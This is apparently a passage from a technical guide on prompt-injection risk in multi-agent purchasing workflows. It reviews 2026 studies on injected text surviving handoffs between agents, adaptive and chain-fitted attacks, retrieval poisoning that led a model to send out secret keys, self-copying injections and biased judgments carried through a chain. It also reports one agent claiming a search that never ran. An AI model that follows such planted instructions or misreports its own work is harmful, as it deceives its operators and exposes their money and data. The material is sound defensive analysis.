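A low rate may also mean that the test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and that OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find more weaknesses. In a competition described by Dziemian (2026) in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, 464 human attackers made more than 272,000 attempts to take over an agent without its user noticing. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models tested.

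An intake stage that copies prices from a bid onto a form is not much like a browser or a coding environment, so the company should treat these figures as a range to try in the formula until it has tested its own workflow.

### A bidder who keeps trying

A malicious bidder plants injections deliberately, whereas the formula assumes they occur at random. For the items that bidder writes, *q* is therefore 1, and the risk depends on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%. A bidder in the laptop purchase supplies a bid, two data sheets, a certificate, an email and a website, which gives it six places to try an injection in one purchase.

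The table compares the risk from random injections with the risk from a determined bidder for several values of *s*. The middle columns assume that each purchase involves 20 items and that 1% of all items carry an injection.

| Value of *s* | Chance per purchase | Expected successes in 1,000 purchases | Ten independent tries by one bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (Opus 5, general test) | 0.04% | 0.4 | 2% |
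| 0.5% (Opus 4.8, general test) | 0.1% | 1 | 5% |
| 5% (assumed) | 1% | 10 | 40% |
| 7.03% (Opus 4.8, coding) | 1.4% | 14 | 52% |
| 17.8% (Opus 4.6, graphical interface) | 3.5% | 36 | 86% |

In practice, repeated attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The gap is probably because some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so even a hundred attempts in a hard one add little to the overall success rate.

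Attackers also tend to repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated attack tools that researchers used to train a small model to resist injections. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks worked on them. At worst, the model trained on the larger collection failed in 19 tasks, and the model trained on the smaller one failed in 11. The researchers think that many attacks in the larger collection were the same trick in different words. A vendor that reports thousands of failed attacks on its product may have tested only a few tricks.

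Attackers also vary in skill. In one red-teaming competition, Gray Swan counted 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success. These attempts may include attacks other than injection, but they show that an average can be misleading. A company with one skilled attacker among its bidders faces a higher *s* than the average.

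### Attackers that learn from each answer

An attacker that learns from its failures can do better than one that doesn't. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had one model attack another for up to 15 rounds. The attacker saw the defender's earlier answers and could change its approach, while the defender started every round with no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took both roles in 21 tasks, for a total of 945 contests.

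In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded in 1.0% of contests against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising. The increase alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison on three tasks. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the answers won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, but the difference remains large without them.

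A bidder's chances therefore depend partly on how much feedback the company gives. A portal that immediately shows whether a bid meets every requirement gives the bidder a result after each try, while a rejection letter months later provides much less information.

A bidder that knows which model the company uses could also practise on that model beforehand. When Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests, the attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the same model and in 11.8% against the other two. Transfer between different models varied widely. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* describes an earlier competition in which 15% to 50% of attacks transferred between models.

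Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started each round in a fresh session, but in only 17 of 54 when it had a memory of earlier rounds. A workflow that opens a new session for each bid keeps the bidders' texts apart, but it leaves its models with no record of a bidder's earlier attempts. An ordinary program could count suspicious documents for each supplier without putting any of their text back into a model's context.

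#### The vendor assessment and the invoice

Two of the 21 tasks resemble purchasing. In the vendor assessment, the attacker wrote one answer in a questionnaire and won if the model gave the vendor a security score of at least 70. The attacker lost all 15 contests against Opus and all 15 against GPT-5.4, but won seven of 15 against Gemini. The results against Gemini depended heavily on which model wrote the attack. Attacks written by Gemini won five of five contests, those by Opus won two of five, and those by GPT-5.4 won none of five.

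In the invoice task, the attacker controlled the content of an invoice that a restocking model processed, and won if the model ordered more than 10,000 units of any item. The attacker never won in 15 contests against each model. However, an order for 9,000 unneeded units would not have counted as a win, and zero wins in 15 contests against a given model are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%.

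No model was the safest in every task. Attacks that claimed false authority to get a research paper accepted succeeded in 26 of 60 contests against Gemini, one against GPT-5.4 and none against Opus. But Opus revealed a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 contests, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini. A company should therefore estimate *s* separately for each stage's task, even if all its stages use the same model.

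Jain and colleagues also added a paragraph to the model's instructions, telling it to trust the main text over later additions that contradict it. Across six tasks, successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 contests. In the vendor assessment, they fell from six to one out of 45, but these counts are too small to be sure of an effect. The paragraph eliminated successful attacks in the research-paper task but made no difference in the leaked-secret task. It would also do little against a bidder who puts the false claim in the main text of the bid.

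All three models are older than Opus 5 and Gemini 4, so newer models may well resist more of these attacks. The benchmark also tested a single stage without tools, so its rates measure how often one model gives the wrong output, not how often an attack results in a payment.

### Models and sources that fail together

Adding a second model helps less than multiplying the two failure rates suggests. Suppose an attack must mislead both the comparison model and the approval model, and each is misled by 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.25% of attacks mislead both. If they are the same model and the second fails in 67.2% of the cases where the first does, 3.4% of attacks mislead both, about 13 times as many. If they are different models and the second fails in 11.8% of those cases, the figure is 0.6%. Jain and colleagues measured the 67.2% and 11.8% rates on identical tasks, whereas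 comparison and approval are different tasks, so these results are only rough estimates.

Sources can also fail together. The 20 items in the laptop purchase have far fewer than 20 independent authors, and three bidders selling the same laptop may all attach the same data sheet. But repetition doesn't always give an attacker more influence. In an experiment described in a later section, additional comments did not shift a model's judgment further.

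More sources can reduce the risk if the workflow requires them to agree. Suppose three independent sources are each wrong 10% of the time. If one wrong source is enough to mislead the workflow, this happens in 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, of cases. If the workflow accepts a statement only when at least two sources support it, the chance of accepting a false one is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8%. This assumes that wrong sources always support the same false statement. Honest mistakes often differ from one another, so for them the true figure would be lower.

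The chance that agreeing sources are all wrong can be much higher when the sources are dishonest. If three sources each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and half of that 10% comes from a cause that makes all three wrong at once, the chance that their agreement is false rises to 5.8%. If the three sources are a bidder's offer, certificate and website, their agreement is almost no evidence that a warranty is real, because the bidder could have written the same false warranty in all of them. The company should count authors instead of documents. It could, for example, look up the warranty in the manufacturer's register, using an address that didn't come from the bid.

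### Getting a planted document selected

The laptop workflow reads every document it receives, but other workflows search an archive of old bids or emails and give the model only the closest matches. In those workflows, an injection has no effect until the search selects the document that contains it.

Retrieval is a real obstacle for ordinary injections, because the search must select the planted text before the model can read it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested planted text in 11 standard document collections, one of which holds 8.8 million documents. When users asked ordinary questions, the search never selected text that had not been adapted to it. When the researchers optimised the text for a particular question, the search selected it nearly 100% of the time across eight embedding models (which measure how closely a text matches a question).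 A single planted document was enough, and the defences they tested did not reliably keep it out.

Chang and colleagues also tested the whole route from search to action. When a user asked a multi-agent system to summarize emails on a common topic, one planted email got GPT-4o to send out secret access keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o is old, and the best current models would probably follow the instruction less often. But a more resistant model wouldn't stop the search from selecting the planted email, because a separate program does the search.

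The share of bad documents in an archive is therefore a poor value for *q*. If one document in 10,000 carries an injection and the model reads five chosen at random, it has a 0.05% chance of reading the bad one, but that chance is close to 100% if the attacker optimised the document for the question. Where outsiders can add to the archive, the designer should assume that the model will read the planted document, and should estimate the risk from *s* and the later handoffs alone.

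## Measuring whether an injected instruction survives a handoff

The estimate for the laptop purchase assumed that each handoff passes on half of the injections it receives. A company can measure the actual rate instead, but it has to check what each handoff passes on as well as the final result. Suppose a tester hides an instruction in a bid and the purchase still comes out right. The intake model may have left the instruction out of its summary, so no later stage received it. Or the summary may have included the instruction, and the comparison model happened not to follow it. The second case is much less safe, because changing the comparison model could be enough to make the same attack succeed.

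### Four points to measure

Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, looked for injected text at four points along its path. Every injection contained a canary, a unique harmless marker that a program can search for in whatever the agents read and write. In the laptop purchase, the four points would be:

- the intake model sees the text (the marker is in what the extraction program took from the bid);
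- the intake model stores it (the marker is on the form or in the summary);
- a later stage reads it (the marker is in the comparison model's input);
- a later stage acts on it (the marker is in an outgoing order or message).

Let *e* be the share of attacked runs that reach the first point. Let *w*, *r* and *a* be the shares that go on from each point to the next: from seen to stored, from stored to read, and from read to acted on. The attack success rate is then

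*e* × *w* × *r* × *a*.

In a longer workflow, *w* and *r* occur again at each further handoff. The attack fails if any factor is zero. If *w* is zero, the handoff is clean and any model can safely read it, but if only *a* is zero, the instruction is still in the company's records and the next model that reads them might follow it.

A marker shows where the injected text went, but not what effect it had. If the intake model obeys the hidden sentence and enters a three-year warranty, the form contains a false entry but no marker, so the test would wrongly record that the injection stopped at intake. The next section covers effects that pass between stages without the instruction itself.

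### The canary study

Wang carried out 950 runs in March and April 2026 with five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek Chat v3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 508 runs, the agents read text that contained an injection. Another 256 were clean runs for comparison, and the remaining 186 used PDF files or audio transcripts. The agents had to summarise a source and email the summary to a supervisor. The injection told them to send a report to an attacker's address.

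Every model saw every injection in the text runs. In the PDF tests, GPT-5-mini did not open the file in any of its 18 runs, so it saw no injections and did none of its work. The abstract's figure of 100% exposure for all models is therefore true only of the text runs.

The test closest to a purchasing workflow was a relay between two agents. The first agent read a web page or PDF and wrote a summary into a shared memory. The second agent, which had no access to the original source, read the memory and sent the report. The table shows the results when both agents used the same model and had no added defence.

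| Model | Web page: stored | Web page: acted on | PDF: stored | PDF: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Did not open the file | Did not open the file |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

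When the injection came from a web page, the outcome depended on whether the first agent included it in its summary. The two Claude models left it out in all 40 runs, although Wang's confidence interval is consistent with a true pass-through rate of up to 8%. GPT-5-mini let it through in 3 of 20 runs. Three models stored the marker, in 19 runs altogether, and the second agent read it and acted on it in all 19. The study does not establish why the Claude models left the injection out. Their training, their instructions or the design of the memory tool could each be responsible.

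An attack could succeed without disturbing the agent's real work. In one type of run, the agent sent the correct report to the supervisor and then sent another to the attacker. A company that checked only whether the supervisor had received the report would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, an order stage could place the right order and also email one bidder's prices to another bidder.

Wang also measured how far the wording of each step strayed from the original task. In his example, attacked and clean runs looked the same until the harmful email. A program trained on this and other signals did no better than chance on types of attack that were not in its training data. Such measurements may help investigators after an attack, but they would not have stopped the email in this example.

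#### Changing who writes and who reads

When the PDF contained a visible injection, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku acted on it in the relay, but GPT-4o-mini had stored it every time and Haiku never had. Wang then paired different models. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory, DeepSeek acted on the injection in three of three runs and Haiku in two of three. When Haiku wrote the memory, the injection did not reach GPT-4o-mini in any of three runs.

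Haiku never stored an injection itself, but it acted on one that another agent had stored. Wang infers that Haiku's protection works when it writes a summary but not when it reads one. If so, a company that uses a cheap model at intake and saves its most resistant model for the order stage, because that is where money is spent, may have placed the two models in the wrong order.

Three runs are too few to establish this, and Haiku's result of two out of three has a confidence interval of 21% to 94%. The counting method adds some doubt, because a run counted as a successful attack if the marker appeared anywhere in an outgoing message, even if the agent was only quoting the stored text in an honest report to the supervisor. Wang checked 22 successful text attacks by hand for refusals that quoted the marker and found none, but he does not report the same check for the PDF runs. The result is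 still a good reason to test the order stage with a contaminated form, even if its model does well when it reads the bids directly.

#### The same model on different input channels

DeepSeek never acted on an injection that Wang had placed in its memory before the run began (0 of 24), but always acted on one that arrived in the result of a web or database query (8 of 8). The overall attack success rate of 25% doesn't describe either channel. A tester who tried only one channel would have wrongly concluded that the model always resists injections or never does.

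Wang tentatively suggests that DeepSeek gives less weight to stored records than to live results. But in the relay, the second DeepSeek agent also got the injection from memory, and it acted on it in every run. A general tendency to discount memory can't explain both results. The text the first agent wrote may have differed from the text Wang planted, or the instruction may have looked more relevant to one task than to the other.

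GPT-4o-mini's overall rate of 53% is also misleading, because attacks succeeded every time in three of the four text tests and never in the other. In that test, the injection told the agent to raise its own permissions first, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs across all five models. Wang thinks this injection was too crude, so the low figure shouldn't reassure anyone.

*CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, supports the finding that the channel matters. The agents received the same malicious text in a file, a log, and an error message returned when they ran something. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 8.9% of runs from the file, 35.6% from the log and 93.3% from the error message. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. An agent trying to fix a failure has a reason to do what the error message recommends.

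The laptop workflow could easily gain a channel like this. If the order stage sends its purchase order to the supplier's ordering system and reads the reply, a dishonest supplier can reject the order with a message about how to correct it. That message would bypass intake and go straight to the stage that makes payments, so the channel needs its own arrow on the map and its own test.

#### Defences on the wrong channel

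Wang tested three simple defences, separately and together. One scanned text for suspicious keywords before it entered the memory. Another used a second model to check the agent's outgoing requests, and the third put labels around outside text to mark it as a document. None of them lowered the attack success rate from 100% for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek in the web-page relay or the query test. The labels cut GPT-4o-mini's success at its real task from 63% to 50%. The paper reports eight runs for each combination, or 128 in total, but lists only 80 attacked runs with a defence, so the sample may have been smaller.

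Wang's explanation is that each defence watched a different channel from the one the attack used. This fits the second model well, because it examined outgoing requests while the injection came in with the results, and it failed in the same way with PDFs. The explanation fits the keyword scan less well. The scan cannot catch text that was in memory before the run, but in the relay the first agent wrote the injection into memory during the run, when the scan should have caught it. The scan did work with PDFs, where none of 12 attacks succeeded. Wang does not explain the difference.

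The designer can mark on the workflow map which arrows each defence inspects. For instance, a filter on writes to the supplier file does not inspect notes already in the file.

#### White text in a PDF

Some of the PDFs contained the injection in tiny white type, like the bid in the laptop example. DeepSeek acted on the white text in all three runs, as it did with visible text. GPT-4o-mini acted on the white text in one of three runs and on the visible text in none. Wang points out that the extraction program placed the white text before the rest of the document, which may have made it more prominent. But a difference of one run could be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that hiding the text from people did not weaken the attack.

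#### How far the results carry over

The samples are small, with 8 to 36 runs for most text results and three for each PDF result. Wang set the models to choose the most likely output each time, so repeated runs of the same test may add little information. All runs used the same kind of job, and the injections were undisguised commands. A bidder's instruction phrased as an ordinary remark about the offer might survive a summary that would drop an obvious command.

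The models are also older than Opus 5 and Gemini 4, and newer ones may do better at every point. The method will still be useful when these figures are out of date, because a company can count markers at its own handoffs with whatever models it uses.

### A workflow with ten agents

A longer workflow has more stages that could detect an attack. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a workflow with ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator assigned to check the others' work. All ten agents in each run used the same model, which was GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The study reports 1,080 attacked runs and 90 clean ones across 20 tasks, but 20 tasks would give only 720 attacked runs, while 30 would fit both totals.

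Each of the four types of attack had its own definition of success.

| Attack | Where it starts | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | Outside text | It crosses at least two handoffs and no agent flags it | 61–72% |
| False plans and reviews | Inside the workflow | The coordinating agent accepts them without checking | 79–83% |
| False signal that the work is complete | Inside the workflow | The agents follow less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
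| Substituted agents | Inside the workflow | Later agents accept the false result and forward it | 76–78% |

The study calls injection in retrieved content the most effective of the four attacks, but this attack had the lowest success rates. "Most effective" may refer to damage, since this attack reduced the accuracy of the final answers most. The different definitions of success also make the attacks hard to rank.

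Only the injection in retrieved content resembles a dishonest bid. The other attacks assume that someone already controls an agent or the messages between agents. They show what could happen after a bidder has taken over the intake stage, but not how likely a bidder is to do so.

Once an attack had succeeded, the workflow seldom returned to the right answer. The highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the attacker substituted agents. For injections in retrieved content, every model recovered in fewer than 10% of cases, and the injected material typically crossed four to six handoffs. The three checking agents may have helped so little partly because they used the same model as the agents they checked.

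Wang's relay had the same structure throughout, but the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the structure of the workflow, not the choice of model, determines whether an attack succeeds, and they support this with a formula for the success rate that has no term for the model. But the formula depends on the messages that agents send one another, and a model writes those messages, so the choice of model still affects the success rate.

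Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. It stored no injections in 20 runs of Wang's web-page relay, but the attack success rate in the ten-agent workflow was at least 61%. The content of the attacks probably explains much of this gap. Wang's injection was an open command to send an email, which doesn't belong in a summary. Bappy and colleagues also used invented citations and false statements that a task was complete. A model summarizing a document faithfully may well keep these because they look like part of the document.

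In the ten-agent study, Bappy and colleagues also cite 147 recorded runs of other agent systems as evidence that the same weaknesses occur in real use. They found 452 errors in these runs that an attacker might be able to provoke. But these were ordinary errors, made when nobody was attacking the systems. In one run, an agent wrote that its search agent had found certain facts, although no search had taken place. Some of the systems had only one agent, so their runs included no handoffs between agents.

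These errors still matter to a purchasing department, because a supplier check could report a certificate lookup that never happened and the comparison stage couldn't detect it. But they can't show how often injected instructions survive a handoff.

### Attacks fitted to the chain

Some experiments suggest that a chain of agents is much safer than a single one. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested two known attacks, Crescendo and one that uses misleading pop-up windows. The attacks succeeded in 36.7% to 76.7% of attempts against single agents but never succeeded against the three multi-agent systems tested (Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL).

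The comparison is less favourable to multi-agent systems than it looks, because the tests defined failure differently. A single agent failed if it clicked on the pop-up or gave a wrong answer, whereas a multi-agent system failed only if it did something harmful, such as deleting a file. In one of the multi-agent tests, the pop-up misled the agent that browsed the web, but the harmful instruction never reached the agent that could delete files.

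Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for the whole chain, fitting the injected text to the roles of the agents it had to pass through so that each would treat it as part of its normal work and pass it on. They ran the attack 50 times in each of 180 configurations, which covered three models and five ways of connecting the agents. They reported success rates of 40% to 78% overall, and 40% to 70% when the agents formed a simple chain, the layout most like a purchasing workflow.

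Liang and colleagues also repeated the attack without knowing how the agents were connected, and this test best explains the gap between 0% and 78%. The success rate for harmful actions fell to between 0% and 8%, close to the zero for the two older attacks. Harmless but irrelevant actions, such as inspecting an unrelated file, succeeded more often, at between 14% and 42%. Most of the chain's apparent protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing how the agents were connected.

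The most useful action for a bidder, such as getting a model to recommend a particular laptop, also looks harmless. The comparison stage normally produces a recommendation, so a later model would have no reason to refuse it. An instruction to delete files, by contrast, would be out of place at every stage of a purchase. The higher rates for irrelevant actions may therefore be a better guide to procurement than the rates for harmful ones, although neither test involved choosing a supplier.

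#### What the bidder would need to know

The attacker in the study learned the layout by sending questions to the system and examining its final answers. The reconstructed layouts were very accurate, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on average. A bidder usually can't question a customer's purchasing software this way, but it might know which product the customer uses and try out a copy, or hire someone who used to work for the customer. Even a guess could be fairly good, since most purchasing departments read bids, compare them, approve one and then place the order.

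The results also allow a rough estimate of how often an attack succeeds once the first agent has failed. With GPT-4o in the Magentic-One system, the harmful version of the attack took over the first agent in an average of 64% of runs and produced the harmful action in an average of 46%. Roughly 73% of the attacks that got past the first agent therefore survived the rest of the path. In the earlier estimate, only 12.5% survived three handoffs, so a designer who wants to allow for a well-informed bidder should use a much higher figure.

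The models in this study are GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all since replaced by newer versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was generally the easiest to attack, while Wang found no successful text attack on the two Claude 4.5 models. A supplier's models may behave differently from one version to the next, so a company should repeat its measurements whenever a stage gets a new model.

#### Where the fitted attack stopped

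Liang and colleagues also attacked two existing applications, one for research and one for financial trading, and succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%). They allowed up to ten rounds of revision for each scenario and needed four on average, so 85% is not the success rate of a single attempt.

In two of the three failures, the injected text ended up in a stored file that no agent read again. In the third, the agent received mostly numbers in a table, and little of the injected text was left after the program had prepared the data. Both obstacles could occur in a purchasing workflow. But the supplier file in the laptop example is meant to be read again, so a study that ended with the first purchase would record a failed attack even though the note was still in the file and could affect the next purchase.

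The same study proposes a defence that restricts agents when their inputs look inconsistent, and reports that it blocks 94.8% of attacks. That figure includes attacks that would have failed without the defence. The average success rate fell from 48.4% to 5.2%, so the defence stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This is still a large improvement, but Liang and colleagues tested the defence only with GPT-4o in one system.

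### Write points and self-copying injections

An injection spreads furthest when a stage stores it where other stages will read it. The attack persisted in five of the 12 cases from 2024 in the review by Brodt and colleagues. A stored instruction that fails at first can still work when it is read again, because the model may be different or the task more suitable.

Researchers have studied how injections survive handoffs by using ones that tell an agent to copy them into whatever it writes next. A bidder doesn't need such an injection to win one contract, but the experiments show what repeated handoffs do to text. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed injections over up to five hops between agents, with 30 chains for each method of transmission. At each hop, 74% of the injections survived when a model had to write the text out again, 86% when the agents shared a link,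 and 96% when they passed on a file package.

Over three hops at these rates, about 41% of rewritten injections would survive, compared with 64% sent by link and 88% in files. The rewritten text gradually lost its tone of authority, and its instructions became vaguer. A link or file keeps the original wording no matter how many times agents pass it on. An intake stage that attaches the original bid to its summary therefore lets later stages check the summary, but it also passes them the full injection.

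Once an injection was in an agent's configuration file, it remained there after five restarts in all 90 trials, and no agent removed it on its own.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes assistants that are not directly connected and encounter the injection only in documents their users exchange. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and no outside help, the injection reached at least one assistant in 38% of runs, a second hop in 30% and a third in 12%. It was lost mainly because assistants left it out when they wrote a new document, and less because they paraphrased it. This agrees with Wang's finding that an injection is most likely to disappear when a summary is written.

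The attack did better when an outside service restored the original text in every new document. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a more recent model, it reached a first hop in 80% of runs, a second in 57% and a third in 40%. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it reached a third hop in 93%. The unaided test used a different model, so the gap does not measure the effect of the service alone. The assistants also had to be able to connect to the service, so a company that blocks connections to unknown addresses would stop this form of the attack.

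Even with this help, the main limit on the spread was how often assistants wrote the injection into new documents. Assistants that read a contaminated document adopted the attacker's goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. In a larger simulation, one document directly infected 14 of 30 assistants over 41 time steps.

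## Recognising a biased judgment that carries no instruction

A canary can show that injected text disappeared at the first handoff, but the text may already have changed the judgment of the stage that read it. That stage then passes on a score, ranking or reason with no trace of the cause. Praise or criticism in outside text can also shift a model's judgment, even if the text contains no instruction.

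Suppose the website of one bidder in the laptop purchase is full of glowing testimonials. The supplier check would normally rate this bidder as medium risk, but after reading the testimonials it rates the bidder as low risk. Its note correctly states how long the bidder has been in business and how quickly it delivers. The comparison stage receives a summary that contains no instruction, along with a wrong rating. An auditor could find the false warranty entry by comparing it with the bid, but no document contains the correct risk rating to compare this one with.

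### Ten comments and three agents

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, measured how far a shift in one agent's judgment carries through a chain of agents. Their 32 cases came from Taiwan's 2025 campaigns to recall elected officials before the end of their terms. Three agents judged in turn whether an official should be recalled, and each passed its stance, confidence and a short reason to the next. All three also read the same evidence from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook pages.

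The first agent also saw ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favour of the recall. The researchers ran the same chains without the comments and calculated the effect on the agent at position *h* as

δₕ = average of (stance with the comments − stance without them),

where stances run from −1 (strongly against the recall) to +1 (strongly for it). The comments shifted the first agent by +0.171, about half a step on the seven-point scale that the agents used. The shift fell to +0.105 at the second agent and +0.078 at the third, which is 54% less than at the first.

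When only the first agent saw the comments, the shift at the second and third agents averaged 0.091. In another version, all three agents saw the comments, and that average rose by 0.032, or about a third.

The first agent's shift was +0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, +0.17 for GPT-4.1 and +0.07 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's average verdict changed from against the recall to for it, yet in Wang's relay the same model left every injection out of its summaries. A model that ignores planted commands may still be easy to sway, so a company should test for each weakness separately.

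### Re-anchoring

The later agents moved part of the way back to the judgment they would have reached from the official evidence alone. Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring. Let *u* be the stance that an agent receives, *b* the stance it would take from the evidence alone, and *ρ* the share of the distance that it moves back. Its own stance is then

*s* = *u* + *ρ*(*b* − *u*).

An agent with *ρ* = 0 copies what it receives, and one with *ρ* = 1 ignores it. In the 366 handoffs where *u* and *b* differed, *ρ* averaged 0.24. At that average, an agent that received +0.33 but would have chosen −0.33 by itself would end up at about +0.17.

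In the detailed figures, the correction grows less than proportionally with the disagreement, although the abstract describes it as proportional. Agents corrected by 0.128 when the two stances were one step apart and by 0.222 when they were at least three steps apart. One step is 0.33 on the −1 to +1 scale, so if the corrections use that scale too, agents removed about 38% of the smallest gaps and at most 22% of the largest. A large distortion may therefore survive a handoff better than a small one.

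Agents copied the stance they received in 76% of these handoffs when the sender was the same model, and in 53% when it was a different one. Using different models for successive stages might therefore limit the bias, but the shift also shrank in chains built from a single model, and the difference between the two kinds of chain could be due to chance.

An agent can re-anchor only if it has evidence to return to. Every agent in the study had the full official record and was told in the handoff to form its own judgment from it. The approval stage in the laptop purchase has the recommendation, the forms and the purchasing rules, but no evidence for assessing a bidder's risk. It would probably accept the low grade, although Hsu and colleagues did not test agents without their own evidence.

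### Reasons and bare scores

The written reason accounted for most of the shift. With the full handoff, the later agents' judgments ended up an average of 0.097 away from their evidence-only judgments. The distance fell to 0.021 when the handoff included only the stance and the confidence, and to 0.067 when it included the reason without the numbers. A reason can also state an opinion outright, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the opinion.

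This result favours the fixed-form handoffs discussed in the next section, but a bare score can also bias a later stage. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs the models also saw a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw the note. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41. The share of texts they passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points respectively.

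Both studies tested these two models, so the choice of model doesn't explain why their results differ. The size of the disagreement may explain it, since the random scores averaged about 2 for texts of fairly good quality, while ten comments had moved the stances by only half a step. Another possible reason is that Hsu and colleagues told each agent to judge for itself, though a warning to disregard the earlier score did not reduce its effect when Kapetanovic and colleagues tried one. In a purchase, a poor grade left in the supplier file could count against a bidder even if the later stage is given no reason for the grade.

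### What the reasons leave out

An auditor who searched the agents' reasons for claims from the comments would have found very few. Only 14 of the first agent's 288 reasons (4.9%) repeated such a claim, and the other 274 still came with an average shift of +0.147. However, the reasons became more negative in tone in 28 of the 32 cases.

Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments worked through tone instead of argument. This conclusion may be too strong, because the model that checked the agents' reasons was instructed not to count a claim that also followed from the official evidence. The comments could have led an agent to pick different facts from that evidence, and every sentence in its reason would still be true. The same search would not flag the supplier check's note about fast delivery.

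Strong wording had more effect than quantity. Ten extreme comments shifted the first agent by 0.205 and ten mild ones by 0.104. Fifty comments had less effect than ten, and a hundred had about the same. If product reviews work the same way, one furious review of a rival's laptop may matter more than dozens of lukewarm ones, and an auditor should read the most strongly worded reviews first.

A model's step-by-step reasoning is also an unreliable record of what influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 open-weight models and found that all of them were more likely to follow a preference without mentioning it when it came from a tool than when it came from the user. Many supplier documents also reach a model through tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes further cases in which the reasoning left out important parts of a decision, even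 though no one had planted a cue.

### From a recall vote to a supplier

Applying the recall study's results to suppliers is an inference. Its question was political and had no agreed right answer, its chains had only three agents, and nobody adapted the comments to survive the handoffs. The models are now old. Comments against the recall had a weaker effect. At the first agent it was −0.066, which could be chance, but the effect on the later agents was clearer.

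A shift in judgment can grow along a chain of agents. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that bias grew from agent to agent, and that the summariser at the end gave more extreme answers than the first agent.

Results with newer models vary widely. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, used one agent to explain patterns in student records and a second to predict which students would fail. They secretly instructed the first agent to favour one sex. To measure the effect, they compared the predictions with those of a clean run:

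shift = (*b*_f − *r*_f) + (*r*_o − *b*_o).

Here *b* is the predicted failure rate in the clean run, *r* is the rate in the biased run, *f* is the favoured group and *o* is the other group. When the instruction favoured girls in mathematics, the shift was 0.228 with Gemini 3, 0.145 with Qwen3.6+ and 0.066 with GPT-5.4. It was close to zero with DeepSeek V3.2 and slightly negative with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The second agent never saw the instruction. An auditor could use the same formula for suppliers by replacing failure rates with rejection rates.

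### Experiments with purchases

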